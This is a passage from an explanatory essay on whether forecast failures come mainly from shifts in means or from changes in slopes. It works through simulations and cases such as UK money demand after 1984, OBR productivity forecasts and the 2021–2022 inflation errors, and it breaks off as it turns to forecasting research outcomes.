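Clements and Hendry (2008) describe how other explanations for forecast failure would differ from a location shift. If the shocks come from a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which extreme values are more common than in a normal one, a large positive error is little help in predicting the sign of the next. If volatility has increased, large errors may follow one another, but they can still have either sign. After a lasting location shift, the errors mostly have the same sign until the forecaster adjusts the model.

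Researchers could test the claim by collecting many forecast failures and measuring how much of the increase in mean squared error comes from the squared average error. It accounts for the whole increase from 1 to 1.64 in the example with a mean shift, but none of the increase from 1 to 1.19 in the example with a slope change. If it accounted for most of the increase in most real failures, that would support Clements and Hendry.

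Their 2008 paper says that systematic failure is common enough to suggest that many shifts persist, but it doesn't make this calculation. Hendry puts the frequency of breaks in annual UK output since 1880 at roughly 15%. This is evidence that breaks are common, but it doesn't show how many forecast failures were one-sided.

A short run of errors with the same sign is also weak evidence of a shifted mean. Four independent errors will all have the same sign one time in eight. Slope changes can produce runs too. If the slope rises from 0.4 to 0.8 while the mean stays fixed, successive one-step errors have a correlation of about 0.52, so several in a row will often have the same sign even though they average zero in the long run. If the slope falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the correlation is about −0.27 and the errors tend to alternate in sign. A researcher therefore has to check whether the average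 error stays away from zero for longer than this correlation would explain.

### The ranking depends on how we judge forecasts

Mean shifts rank as the most damaging source of error partly because Clements and Hendry judge forecasts by bias and squared error. In the original example, the forecast of the level of y ten periods ahead is 3.57 too low on average. For a user who cares only about the change between the ninth and tenth periods, the bias is only about 0.11, because the ninth-period forecast is too low by almost as much.

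Ericsson's comparison of two models of crude oil prices shows how much this choice can matter. The first model's mean squared error was more than four times the second's for forecasts of the price level, but less than half the second's for the price changes implied by the same forecasts.

A constant bias does no harm for some purposes. An investor might use inflation forecasts only to rank ten countries from highest to lowest. If all ten forecasts are 0.8 too low, the bias doesn't change the ranking. But if the forecasts depend on several predictors and some of the slopes have changed, the model may rank the countries in the wrong order, even if its average forecast is right.

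## When does a change in slopes do serious damage?

A slope change that leaves every mean the same adds scatter to the forecasts but no bias. One simulation seems to show that even huge changes of this kind are nearly harmless, but its results depend heavily on the units used to measure their size.

### A simulation with large slope changes

Hendry and Santos (2008), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, wanted to know which changes in an economy a statistical test can detect. They simulated two variables, each depending on the previous values of both, with a shock standard deviation (σ) of 0.01. Each history ran for 100 periods, and the process changed after period 75. For each kind of change, they generated 1,000 histories and applied a Chow test at the 1% level for a change in the model's coefficients.

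One experiment changed all four slopes and both intercepts. The slopes on the two previous values went from 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.5 and −0.2 in the first equation, and from −0.2 and 0.6 to 0.1 and 0.5 in the second. The new intercepts were chosen to keep the long-run means at 3.75 and 0.625. The test detected the change in under 13% of histories, and the plotted data looked much the same as before.

In another experiment, they kept the slopes fixed and moved the two intercepts by 0.05, or 5σ, in opposite directions. This shifted the long-run means by about 6σ and 16σ. The test now detected the change almost every time, even when it lasted only one period.

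Hendry and Santos put the slope changes at 10σ to 40σ and the accompanying intercept changes at roughly 100σ, "vastly larger" than anything likely in a real economy. On their description, a small change is far easier to detect than an enormous one. Hendry had already distinguished shifts in the mean from other changes in this way in *On detectable and non-detectable structural change* (2000).

But σ is a misleading unit for a slope. The largest slope change is 0.4, which equals "40σ" only because σ is 0.01. A slope multiplies a variable's distance from its mean, and in this simulation those distances have standard deviations of only about 1.5σ and 1.2σ. A change of 0.4 in the slope on the second variable therefore typically moves the forecast by about 0.5σ. If the shocks had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.01, the distances would be 100 times as large and the test would detect the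 slope changes just as often, but the same changes would be reported as "0.1σ to 0.4σ".

The intercept changes of 100σ look large for a similar reason. The first variable averages 3.75, which is 375σ above zero, so its intercept must change a lot to keep the mean constant when the slopes change. These intercept changes disappear in mean-deviation form.

In Hendry and Santos's two experiments, the intercept changes increase squared forecast error far more than the slope changes do. The slope changes raise the one-step mean squared error from σ² to about 1.4σ² for the first variable and to between 1.1σ² and 1.2σ² for the second. The intercept changes of 5σ raise it to 26σ². An intercept change of only about 0.65σ would have matched the effect of the slope changes in the first equation. A test that only compares the size of 25 new squared errors with past ones would detect either this smaller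 intercept change or the matching slope changes about one time in ten.

The simulation still illustrates the algebra well, because it shows that coefficients can change a lot with little effect on the data. It doesn't show that slope changes in general are harmless or hard to detect. Even when a mean shift and a slope change are matched, a forecaster who checks the average error will probably notice the mean shift, because an average of 0.65σ over 25 forecasts is more than three standard errors from zero. After the slope change, the average error is still about zero.

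Other simulations give less lopsided results. Bação (2006), in *The Performance of Structural Change Tests*, ran 100,000 replications of a first-order autoregression and tested for a break at the 5% level. The test detected a rise in the slope from 0.3 to 0.6 in only 28% of samples with 50 observations before and 50 after the break, but in 99.9% of samples with 500 on each side. In the smaller samples, it detected a mean shift of one shock standard deviation 99% of the time when the slope was zero, but only 14% of the time when the slope was 0.9, barely above its 11% false-alarm rate at that slope.

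How often tests detect a change is also a poor measure of how much the change harms forecasts. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, argue that forecasters should ignore small breaks, because the variance added by modelling them outweighs the reduction in bias. In a large set of macroeconomic series, they find far fewer breaks that matter for forecasting than standard tests detect.

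But an undetected slope change can matter a great deal when someone uses the model for another purpose. In the Hendry and Santos simulation, a policymaker who used the old slopes to estimate how a shock to one variable would affect the other over the next few periods would get a badly wrong answer. In the 2010 version of their paper, Hendry and Santos suggest re-estimating the model on recent data to look for such changes, but this works only once enough observations have accumulated since the break.

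### How large a slope change equals a mean shift?

To compare the two kinds of change fairly, suppose a forecaster uses one predictor z, with mean κ and standard deviation s, and predicts:

forecast = θ0 + β(z − κ)

After the forecast origin, the constant changes by δ and the slope changes by d. The outcome is now θ0 + δ + (β + d)(z − κ) + error, so:

outcome − forecast = δ + d(z − κ) + error

Because z − κ averages zero and is independent of the original error, the cross terms vanish when we square this and take the average:

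mean squared forecast error = δ² + d²s² + original error variance

A location shift therefore adds δ², and a slope change adds the square of the change times the variance of the predictor. They do equal damage when the slope change times the predictor's standard deviation equals the shift, ignoring signs:

|d| × s = |δ|

A fall in the slope from 2 to 1.5 does as much damage as a shift in the mean of 0.5 if s is 1, or of 3 if s is 6. With several predictors, d(z − κ) becomes a sum with one term per predictor, and the terms can partly offset or reinforce one another when the predictors are correlated.

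In an autoregression with slope ρ, δ is 1 − ρ times the mean shift, because only that part reaches the one-step forecast error. This explains Bação's results for persistent series. With a slope of 0.9, a shift of 1 in the mean gives a δ of 0.1. A fall in the slope from 0.9 to 0.6 changes the forecast error by 0.3 times the series' deviation from its mean. Those deviations have a standard deviation of about 2.3, so the typical effect is at first about 0.7. The test detected that slope change in 52% of samples with 50 observations on each side of the break.

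The formula also shows that a change in a predictor's slope can do serious damage only if the forecasts depend heavily on that predictor. The usual measure of this dependence is R², the share of the variance of y that the model explains. The table shows what happens if the means stay fixed but the slope becomes zero, or changes sign while keeping its size.

| R² before the change | Mean squared error if the slope falls to zero | Mean squared error if the slope changes sign | Mean shift that would match the sign change |
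|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times as large | 2 times as large | 0.9 standard deviations of y |
| 0.5 | 2 times as large | 5 times as large | 1.4 standard deviations of y |
| 0.8 | 5 times as large | 17 times as large | 1.8 standard deviations of y |

A slope change of this kind can't do much damage to a weak model because the slopes contributed little to its forecasts, but it can make a strong model fail badly even when the average forecast remains correct.

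A slope change also damages some forecasts more than others. If s is 1 and the slope changes by 0.5, a forecast made when z is at its mean is unaffected, while one made when z is two standard deviations away is off by 1. A location shift of 0.5 adds the same mean squared error but moves every forecast by 0.5. The slope change is therefore more harmful for a user who mostly cares about unusual cases, such as a bank worried about its riskiest borrowers.

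### When a slope change moves the mean

So far the constant in mean-deviation form has stayed fixed when the slope changed. In the original form of an equation, this rarely happens by itself. Suppose that:

y = 4 + 2z + error

Let z have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, so that y averages 14. If the slope falls to 1 and the intercept stays at 4, the average of y falls to 9. The forecaster's error is now −z plus the original error, which adds an average of 5² + 1² = 26 to the squared error. Of this, 25 comes from the mean of z and only 1 from its variance.

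In general, the share that comes through the mean is κ² / (κ² + s²). It is 96% here, 50% when the predictor's mean equals its standard deviation, and zero when the mean is zero. Many economic variables, such as interest rates, prices and hours worked, have means well above zero, so a change in the slope on one of them will usually cause a location shift unless a change in the intercept offsets it.

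A second economist might write the same equation as y = 14 + 2(z − 5) + error. She would say that the constant had fallen from 14 to 9 and the slope from 2 to 1, while the first economist would say that only the slope had changed. They would be describing the same event and would make the same forecast errors.

A changed slope and a shifted location are competing explanations for a forecast failure only if the predictors are centred, meaning their means have been subtracted. Without centring, one researcher could attribute nearly all of a failure to a changed slope and another could attribute nearly all of it to a shifted mean, and both would be right. Splitting the squared error into bias and variance avoids this problem because the split depends only on the forecasts and the outcomes.

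Researchers who study pay gaps have met the same difficulty. They often use the Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, which divides the difference between two groups' average wages into a part explained by differences in schooling, experience and so on, and an unexplained part. Some then split the unexplained part between intercepts and slopes. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, shows that this split depends on where the predictor's zero point is set.

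For example, suppose hourly wages are 2 + 1.5 × years of schooling in group A and 4 + 1.2 × years of schooling in group B, and that group B averages 12 years. The unexplained gap is 1.6 in favour of group A, with −2 from the intercepts and +3.6 from the slopes. If we instead measure schooling as z, the number of years beyond 12, the equations become 20 + 1.5z and 18.4 + 1.2z, and all of the gap comes from the intercepts. Jann concludes that the split between intercepts and slopes is meaningful only for variables with a natural zero. Forecasters face the same problem, with "before" and "after" in place of the two groups.

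Centring leaves one choice open, because a predictor's mean may move as well. In the equation y = 4 + 2z, let the mean of z rise from 5 to 8 while the slope falls from 2 to 1. A decomposition that Jann describes splits the change in the average of y into three parts:

- The higher mean of z, at the old slope, adds 3 × 2 = 6.
- The lower slope, at the old mean of z, takes away 5 × 1 = 5.
- The interaction of the two changes takes away another 3 × 1 = 3.

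The average of y falls by only 2, from 14 to 12. But a forecaster who observes z and still uses the old equation predicts 20 on average, which is 8 too high. She correctly allows for the increase of 6 but misses the other two parts, which together lower the average by 8. Anyone who looked for a location shift only in y would see the fall of 2 and miss most of the problem.

Even a slope change that doesn't affect the mean of y can cause systematic forecast failure years later, when the mean of the predictor moves, because the two changes interact.

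Some disagreements about forecast failure are also smaller than they appear, because a change in slopes can shift the mean. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure under a Continuous Record* describes abrupt shifts in predictive coefficients as arguably the most common form of forecast instability in practice. Clements and Hendry consider location shifts the most common form. If the predictors have means well above zero, many episodes would fit both descriptions.

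### Slope changes in autoregressions

Castle and colleagues extend the formula for an autoregression's equilibrium mean, μ = γ / (1 − ρ), to a model that has another predictor with slope β and mean λ. The equilibrium mean is then (γ + βλ) / (1 − ρ), so a change in γ, β, λ or ρ can shift it. They call a shift "induced" only if it comes from ρ, and count shifts from β as direct.

The bias from an induced shift changes over time. In the earlier unemployment equation, raising the intercept from 1 to 1.4 makes every one-step forecast 0.4 too low on average. Raising the slope from 0.8 to about 0.857 gives the same equilibrium mean, but the forecasts are at first only about 0.29 too low on average. The error grows to 0.4 as unemployment rises, because the extra slope multiplies a larger number. The bias formula in the 2010 version of Hendry and Santos's paper includes a term for this, which the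 2008 version left out.

Castle and colleagues simulated both kinds of shift to see whether forecasters need to tell them apart. They ran 10,000 replications of each design, with 45 observations in each sample. The process changed after observation 30 and returned to its old form after observation 40, so the forecaster had only five observations from the final regime.

They compared three ways of handling the breaks. The first and simplest was to fit an autoregression and ignore them. The second was to search for steps, which are changes in the intercept at particular dates, and keep only the highly significant ones. The third was to run the same search, then also allow the slope on the previous value of y to change at each date found. As a benchmark, they used a model that was given the dates and types of the breaks, so that only the coefficients had to be estimated.

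The table shows one-step root mean squared forecast errors for three of their designs. The shocks have a standard deviation of 1.

| What changed for ten periods | Breaks ignored | Steps only | Steps and slope changes | Dates and types known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, from 0.9 to 0.5 and back | 2.45 | 3.45 | 1.53 | 1.22 |
| Slope, from 0.5 to 0.9 and back | 1.15 | 1.75 | 1.21 | 1.03 |
| Intercept, from 5 to 0 and back | 2.16 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.08 |

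When the slope had changed, modelling the breaks as steps gave worse forecasts than ignoring them. When the intercept had changed, modelling them as steps worked very well, and allowing for slope changes made the forecasts only slightly worse.

The first row shows why a wrong slope can matter so much. The equilibrium mean falls from 50 to 10 at the first break and returns to 50 at the second. Five periods later, y has recovered only to about 26, so a slope error multiplies a distance from the mean of about −24, and an error of 0.1 moves the forecast by 2.4. The argument that slope errors average out requires this distance to average zero, which it doesn't while the data are still moving toward a new equilibrium.

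In these simulations, slope changes were also easy to detect. When the slope fell from 0.9 to 0.8, the search found a step at the exact date of the first break in 96% of samples, compared with only 8% when the intercept fell from 5 to 4. This is the reverse of the pattern in Hendry and Santos because the mean of y was 50, so a fall of 0.1 in the slope immediately lowered y by 5, while the fall in the intercept lowered it by 1.

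The choice between steps and slopes mattered much less for forecasts that started from the latest value of y and added a predicted change. Their errors were between 1.30 and 1.64 for all three methods in all three designs. These forecasts were less accurate than the best ordinary forecasts but avoided the largest errors.

### Two applications to UK data

Castle and colleagues then fitted a Phillips curve, which relates wage growth to inflation and unemployment, to UK data for 1862–2009 and used it to forecast wage growth for 2010–2018. The model that ignored past shifts had a root mean squared forecast error of 1.89 percentage points. Adding steps for the shifts they found, and indicators for two unusual years, reduced the typical error in fitting the past data from 3.8 to 2.6 points but raised the forecast error to 3.36 points.

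When they let the procedure choose between steps and slope changes, it kept steps around the First World War but replaced those around the 1973 oil crisis with changes in the slope on past inflation. This slope was about 0.5 up to 1973, 1.4 in 1974 and 1975, and 0.7 afterwards. The forecast error fell to 2.59, still higher than that of the model with no shifts. A simple autoregression had a lower error than all of them, at 1.68, and an automatic method that averages several simple forecasts reached 1.25.

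The results for UK unemployment were more favourable. A model without shifts had a forecast error of 0.67 percentage points, and adding seven steps reduced it only to 0.65. Castle and colleagues then replaced the 1974 step with a change in the slope on the previous year's unemployment, which cut the forecast error to 0.40. Both versions fitted the past equally well, with a typical error of 0.81 points. With the slope change, the slopes on the previous two years' unemployment sum to about 0.66 up to 1974 and 0.89 afterwards, so unemployment returned to its mean more slowly after the oil crisis.

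The unemployment result shows that misdescribing a change in slope can harm forecasts decades later. However, it rests on one series and one forecast period, and the improvement came from changing a single term. The Phillips curve is weaker evidence, because the model failed several standard tests and the authors warn against concluding that the oil crisis changed how people formed inflation expectations. The method didn't help with monthly UK GDP during the pandemic, and the authors decided that those bad forecasts didn't come from a changed slope after all.

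### A shift in one group only

The difference between a slope and a mean also depends on how a model treats groups. Suppose unemployment averages 5% in northern towns and 7% in southern towns, and that there are equally many of each. A pooled model, fitted to all the towns together, could be:

rate = 5 + 2 × South + error

Here South equals 1 for a southern town and 0 for a northern one. Jann writes the difference between men's and women's wages in the same way. If the average in the South rises to 9% and the North stays the same, the coefficient on South rises from 2 to 4. The same change would be a location shift of 2 points in a separate model of the South, but a change in a slope in the pooled model. If the pooled model used the South as the base and included an indicator for the North, there would be both a location shift and a change in a slope, because the intercept would rise from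 7 to 9 and the coefficient on North would fall from −2 to −4.

The old pooled model's forecasts are now 2 points too low in the South and still correct in the North. Across all towns they are 1 point too low on average, and the mean squared error rises by 2. Half of this increase is squared bias and the other half is variance.

When a shift affects a share p of the cases, the same share p of the added squared error appears as overall bias. If only a tenth of the towns are in the South, a 2-point rise there makes the forecasts 0.2 points too low on average, and 90% of the added squared error looks like scatter. If the South rises by 2 points and an equally large North falls by 2, the overall bias is zero, even though each town's forecasts are off by 2 points on average.

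A forecaster can find such shifts by calculating the average error separately for each group, but she has to know which groups to check. If she leaves the group indicator out of the model, part of the difference between the groups shows up in the slopes of other variables. Suppose a predictor averages 1 unit higher in southern towns and has a standard deviation of 1 within each region. When she refits the pooled model after the South's rise of 2 points, the slope on that predictor will be 0.4 higher, although its effect within each region hasn't changed. Similarly, a lower success rate in one field of research could look like a change in the value of the feature most common in that field.

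## Does the economic record support the claim?

If Clements and Hendry are right, squared bias should account for most of the accuracy lost in real forecast failures. Few published cases include enough numbers to check this, but the UK demand for money in the late 1980s is one that does.

### UK money demand after 1984

Narrow money, or M1, is roughly cash plus the balances in current accounts. Before 1984, UK current accounts paid no interest, so the cost of holding money was the interest people gave up by not lending it. Economists measured this cost with a market rate, the three-month rate on loans to local authorities. The Banking Act of 1984 allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts. This made money cheaper to hold, but a model that used only the market rate left this out.

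*Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems* (Hendry, 2005) calculates what such a model would have forecast for each of the 20 quarters from mid-1984 to mid-1989. The model predicted a large fall in money demand during the largest sustained rise on record. Its forecasts of quarterly growth in real money (money adjusted for inflation) were 4.4 percentage points too low on average, with a root mean squared error of 4.9 points. The typical error in the years used to fit the model was 1.3 points.

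The mean squared error therefore rose from about 1.7 to 24.0. The square of the average error is 19.4, which is 87% of the increase.

The theory also predicts the size of the bias fairly well. In the model, people eventually hold about 7.3% less money for each percentage point of interest they give up. Current accounts paid about 7.2% on average over the forecast period, so the equilibrium moved by roughly half the money stock. People closed about a tenth of any gap each quarter, which implies a bias of about 5 points a quarter.

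Hendry then subtracted the rate paid on current accounts from the market rate and changed nothing else in the model. The average error fell to 0.06 points and the root mean squared error to 1.14, slightly better than the model's past fit. The two versions are identical before the Act, so they have the same slopes. Larger shocks or poor estimates therefore can't explain much of the failure.

The corrected forecasts use interest rates and inflation from the same quarter as the outcome, which a real forecaster would not have had. When a larger system forecast those variables too, the average error was 0.7 points and the root mean squared error was 1.59, which is still good. But the system couldn't forecast the net interest rate well, because the correction had moved the shift from the money equation to the interest-rate equation.

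Someone who kept the market rate in the model could describe the same event as a changed slope. If the market rate averaged 12%, say, and current accounts always paid 60% of it, the effect of the market rate on money would have fallen from 7.3 to about 2.9. Since interest rates are well above zero, that change would also have moved the mean of money demand, so the errors would have been one-sided under either description.

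### Productivity, output and unemployment

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes the UK government's official economic forecasts. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, it repeatedly forecast that productivity growth would return to its pre-2008 rate. Growth stayed slow, so the five-year forecasts kept coming out too high.

Here the shift was in a trend. According to the Economics Observatory explainer, the root mean squared error was 3.63 on a productivity index set to 100 in early 2009. A method that quickly replaces the old trend with one estimated from recent data would have reduced it to 1.21, cutting the squared error by almost 90%.

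Castle and Hendry also mention a second cause, unreliable early output figures. Some firms had not yet reported, so statisticians filled the gaps with rules from before the slowdown. Castle and Hendry don't divide the error between the new trend and the bad data, so this case supports the theory less precisely than the money-demand case.

UK output and unemployment behaved very differently in the recession that followed the crisis. Clements, Hendry and their co-workers fitted several models to output growth from 1958 to 2007 and tested them on the 14 quarters starting in early 2008. The models that fitted the past best made large errors. A vector autoregression gave some of the worst forecasts, but a differenced version with the same estimated slopes gave some of the best forecasts of quarterly growth. Differencing a model means using it to forecast the change in growth from one quarter to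 the next, so the old average growth rate drops out.

None of the models tested on 2009–2014 failed to forecast unemployment, even those with no special protection against shifts. The group's main model relates unemployment to the gap between the real interest rate and the growth rate. Growth fell sharply, but the Bank of England also cut interest rates, so the gap changed much less than either rate. Clements and Hendry call this "co-breaking", meaning that shifts in two variables cancel out when the variables are combined. In 1944–49 and 1975–80, when average unemployment did move, methods that adapt quickly had smaller errors.

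This pattern fits the theory, since forecasts failed for the series whose mean had moved and not for the other. But a change in slopes also fits part of it. In 1991–92, a 2% fall in output led to a rise in unemployment from 7% to 10%. In 2008–09, output fell by 6% and unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. For each percentage point of lost output, unemployment rose 1.5 points in the first recession and about 0.4 in the second. A model that predicted unemployment from output growth produced much worse forecasts than the one with interest rates.

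So whether unemployment counts as a forecast failure in 2008–2012 depends on which predictor is used. The group didn't devise its predictor to fit the recession, since Hendry and Clements had published the relation with interest rates several years earlier.

A cluster of very large negative shocks could also explain the output errors. Growth collapsed and then recovered within the 14 quarters, and 14 observations are too few to distinguish such a cluster from a short-lived fall in the average growth rate.

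### Why simple methods did well in the M3 competition

In 2000, Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon published the results of the M3 competition, which compared forecasting methods on 3,003 time series. Simple methods were often as accurate as complicated ones. Clements and Hendry think this is mainly because the successful methods adapt quickly after a location shift. Exponential smoothing, for example, forecasts from an average that gives most weight to the latest observations, so an old mean soon stops affecting the forecast.

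Hendry shows how this works with an even cruder rule, which forecasts that the next change will equal the last one. Most economic series don't keep accelerating, so this rule is about right on average. In the quarter when money demand shifts, both the rule and the equilibrium model miss by about 5 points. One quarter later, the rule's average error is only about 0.5 points, while the equilibrium model's forecast is still 5 points too low.

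On the actual money data, the crude rule had almost no bias and a root mean squared error of 2.25 points, less than half the failed model's 4.9 but about twice the corrected model's 1.14. Differencing the failed model cut its error to 1.8, which was better than the crude rule. Differencing the corrected model was unnecessary and raised its error to 1.79. Hendry compares this extra error to the cost of insurance.

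These results show that adaptation helps, but it can help for more than one reason. A differenced model's forecast equals the original forecast plus the original model's latest error. Suppose the original errors have an average of b and scatter independently around it with variance s². Then:

- The original mean squared error is b² + s².
- After the correction it is 2s², because the bias cancels but two random errors remain.

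The correction therefore reduces the mean squared error if the bias is larger than the standard deviation of the errors, s. If there is no bias but each error has a correlation of r with the one before, the mean squared error after the correction is 2(1 − r)s², which is smaller than the original s² whenever r is above 0.5. The correction can therefore work even if no mean has moved, for example when a model leaves out a variable that changes slowly.

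Hendry also points out that his crude rule can beat an equilibrium-correction model even when every coefficient stays constant, because the latest change in a series reflects everything that affects it, including variables the economist left out of the model. Complicated methods also lose accuracy because they have more coefficients to estimate. So the M3 results are what we would expect from Clements and Hendry's theory, but they can't show how much of the simple methods' success came from location shifts.

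### Models in which only the mean moves

A more direct test compares a model whose mean can change over time with one whose slopes can change too, over a period not chosen for its forecast failures. Bańbura and van Vlodrop (2018) make this comparison in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions with Time Variation in the Mean* for output growth, inflation and short-term interest rates in the euro area, the United States and Japan. They forecast from one quarter to three years ahead over 2000–2016 and re-estimate the models every quarter.

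The first of the four models has fixed means and slopes. In the second, the slopes are fixed but the means drift over time, and the means for growth and inflation are tied to long-term forecasts from the professionals surveyed by Consensus Economics. The third is the same as the second but without the survey information. In the fourth, all the coefficients drift. All four allow the size of shocks to change, so changes in volatility shouldn't favour any one of them.

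The table shows root mean squared errors, in percentage points, for forecasts made two years ahead. For growth and inflation, the forecast is for the average over the second year. The last two columns are approximate because they come from multiplying rounded ratios.

| Forecast | Fixed means and slopes | Moving means, with surveys | Moving means, no surveys | All coefficients moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
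| Euro area growth | 2.47 | 2.14 | 3.10 | 2.57 |
| US growth | 2.21 | 1.96 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Japan growth | 2.52 | 2.56 | 3.07 | 2.56 |
| Euro area inflation | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| US inflation | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.46 | 1.70 |
| Japan inflation | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.37 | 1.20 |
| Euro area interest rate | 1.80 | 1.49 | 1.92 | 2.00 |
| US interest rate | 2.34 | 2.22 | 2.06 | 2.40 |
| Japan interest rate | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

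The model with survey information is the most accurate for the euro area and for US growth and inflation. Across all four horizons, there are 36 comparisons with the model in which everything moves. The survey model's error is smaller in 22, larger in 9, and the same in 5.

Without the surveys, the result changes, and the moving-mean model beats the all-coefficients model in only 13 of the 36 comparisons and loses in 21. It does better for US inflation at every horizon but worse for growth in all three economies at every horizon beyond one quarter. These counts give equal weight to small and large differences, and many of the differences could be due to chance.

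Knowing where the mean had moved evidently helped, but this was hard to learn from the data alone. In seven of the nine rows, the model that inferred the moving mean from the data did worse than the one that kept the mean fixed. The surveys helped only when the forecasters were roughly right. Their long-term forecasts for Japan were a poor guide, and the survey model did slightly worse there than the fixed-mean model for growth and inflation, and much worse for interest rates.

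The success of the survey model fits Clements and Hendry's view that the mean matters most. But Bańbura and van Vlodrop suggest that the all-coefficients model may have done worse either because changes in the mean are the ones that matter or because the larger model overfits. A typical model with three variables and two lags has 21 drifting coefficients, compared with three drifting means. The larger model could forecast badly because its coefficients are hard to estimate, even if some of the slopes really did change.

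Other studies they summarise also have mixed results. Götz and Hauzenberger (2017) got better forecasts by letting only the intercepts vary than by keeping all coefficients constant or letting them all vary. Garnier, Mertens and Nelson (2015) found little change in the slopes of inflation models after allowing for a moving trend. Faust and Wright (2013) found that survey forecasts of inflation do well against statistical models. By contrast, D'Agostino, Gambetti and Giannone (2013) found that letting all coefficients vary improved forecasts of inflation, though not of unemployment or interest rates.

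### Other sources of forecast breakdown

Location shifts are only one reason a model can forecast worse than it fitted past data. In *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, Giacomini and Rossi (2005) derive three reasons the mean squared error can rise in a linear regression with one change at the forecast origin: larger shocks, changed coefficients, and overfitting to the past.

The overfitting part equals 2kσ²/m, where k is the number of coefficients, m is the number of observations used for fitting and σ² is the error variance. With five coefficients, 50 observations and an error variance of 1, the overfitting part is 0.2. A location shift of about 0.45 standard deviations would add the same amount. With 200 observations, the overfitting part falls to 0.05, so overfitting matters mainly for models with many coefficients fitted to short samples.

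Giacomini and Rossi treat changed intercepts and changed slopes as one source of forecast failure. Comparing their account with Clements and Hendry's requires dividing that source into squared bias and added scatter. Giacomini and Rossi's test can help because it works with different measures of loss. The test checks for any fall in accuracy when the loss is the squared error, and for bias when the loss is the error itself. A model that fails the first version and passes the second would be evidence against a location shift.

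They apply the squared-error test to Phillips curve forecasts of US inflation and find some evidence of a breakdown, which they link to the volatility of inflation and to changes in how the Federal Reserve set interest rates. Volatility suggests larger shocks, while a change in monetary policy could alter the slopes, the average inflation rate or both.

Perron and Yamamoto (2018), in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance*, point out that a change in coefficients and a change in error variance may offset one another. If a mean shift creates a bias of 1 while the error variance falls from 2 to 1, the mean squared error stays at 2. A count of forecast failures based on squared errors would miss this shift, even though every forecast has become biased.

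There is also direct evidence that slopes change. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure under a Continuous Record Asymptotic* describes work by Gilchrist and Zakrajšek (2012) on credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay. Part of the spread predicted economic activity better over 1985–2010 than over a sample starting in 1973, perhaps because the bond market had become more developed. Later studies found that credit spreads, and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, have predictive power only in some periods.

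A predictor that works only some of the time has an unstable slope. But when a weak predictor stops working, the mean squared error rises only a little if the means stay the same, so unstable slopes may be common without causing many obvious forecast failures.

The best-known failure in exchange-rate forecasting is harder to classify. Meese and Rogoff (1983) found that economic models forecast exchange rates no better than a rule that predicts no change. Because they compared the models with a rival forecast, their result shows that the models forecast poorly, but not that they failed in Clements and Hendry's sense.

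### The inflation errors of 2021–2022

The European Central Bank's inflation forecast of December 2021 was almost as far off as the Bank of England's. It put eurozone inflation at 3.2% for the end of 2022, but the actual figure was 9.2%. Castle and Hendry attribute the largest part of UK inflation in 2022 to commodity prices, including energy.

A jump in energy prices is a location shift in a variable that most inflation models treat as an external input. But much of the jump came when Russia invaded Ukraine, after the central banks had published these forecasts. The theory therefore applies only to later forecasts, and only if they kept predicting a quick return to 2% after the shift had appeared in the data. UK inflation did return to about 2% in 2024, so its mean may have shifted only temporarily.

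One of Castle and Hendry's own forecasts shows how a wrong slope can contribute to forecast failure. In August 2022 they forecast UK inflation of 12.5% for the year, but the outcome was about 10%. They explain in the Economics Observatory article that they had assumed wages would rise by the full amount of price increases, but wages rose by only 80% of that amount. This share is a slope, and because inflation was far from zero, the error in it pushed the forecast in one direction.

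Newer research suggests that the bias in inflation forecasts depends on economic conditions. According to *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter, Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita (2025) found that the bias in the European Central Bank's forecasts is concentrated in periods when inflation is above 1.8%, so an average over the whole record hides it. The newsletter also reports that Stillwagon (2026) studied how US professional forecasters' errors relate to their latest revisions, and that the usual conclusions reversed once he allowed for breaks in this relation. Such breaks can be in the intercept or the slope, so the result shows that the relation is unstable but not that location shifts caused the instability.

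### Explanations chosen after the event

Clements, Hendry and their co-workers mostly use cases in which forecasts had visibly failed and a shift was easy to see afterwards. Castle and Hendry say that the break in UK productivity looks obvious now but was unclear at the time. The two money-demand models date from 1993 and 1994, several years after the last quarter they "forecast". With hindsight, an economist can often find some variable whose mean moved at the right moment and add it to the model.

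The money-demand case withstands this objection better than most. The cause was a law with a known date, and the interest rate banks paid implies a bias close to the actual one. A forecaster in 1985 could in principle have made a similar correction, although the corrected model also adjusts its interest-rate series for the time people took to learn about the new accounts.

Hindsight is hard to avoid altogether, because statistical tests have trouble finding a break that has only just happened. McCracken (2012), in *Consistent Testing for Structural Change at the Ends of the Sample*, studies tests for a change in the intercept. A test that splits the sample at a fixed fraction, such as halfway, detects a break reliably in large samples only if the number of observations after the break grows faster than the square root of the sample size. The test works best if the researcher already knows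 the break date. Perron and Yamamoto find that with a badly chosen date, some tests of forecast breakdown can become less likely to detect a change as the change gets larger.

Researchers outside the group often repeat the claim, which can make it look better tested than it is. McCracken writes that intercept breaks are one of the most common reasons for predictive failure, but he cites Clements and Hendry for this rather than testing it. He also cites Stock and Watson (1996), who found that a large percentage of economic variables have structural breaks. This makes it plausible that breaks cause many failures, but a break can be in a slope as well as a mean.

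The record gives good reason to suspect an outdated mean or trend when a model's errors have the same sign for several years. It gives much weaker support to the claim that location shifts cause most forecast failures, because none of these studies measures how much of the error was bias across a representative set of failures. The comparison by Bańbura and van Vlodrop doesn't select cases because their forecasts failed, but it measures ordinary accuracy over 17 years, and its results for moving means depend heavily on the surveys.

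## How does the result carry over to predicting which research pays off?

A model trained to judge research often gives each project a probability of success, such as the chance that a drug works or an experiment replicates. Clements and Hendry's algebra is for continuous quantities and needs some adjustment for probabilities, which must stay between 0 and 1, because a linear model can predict values outside that range.

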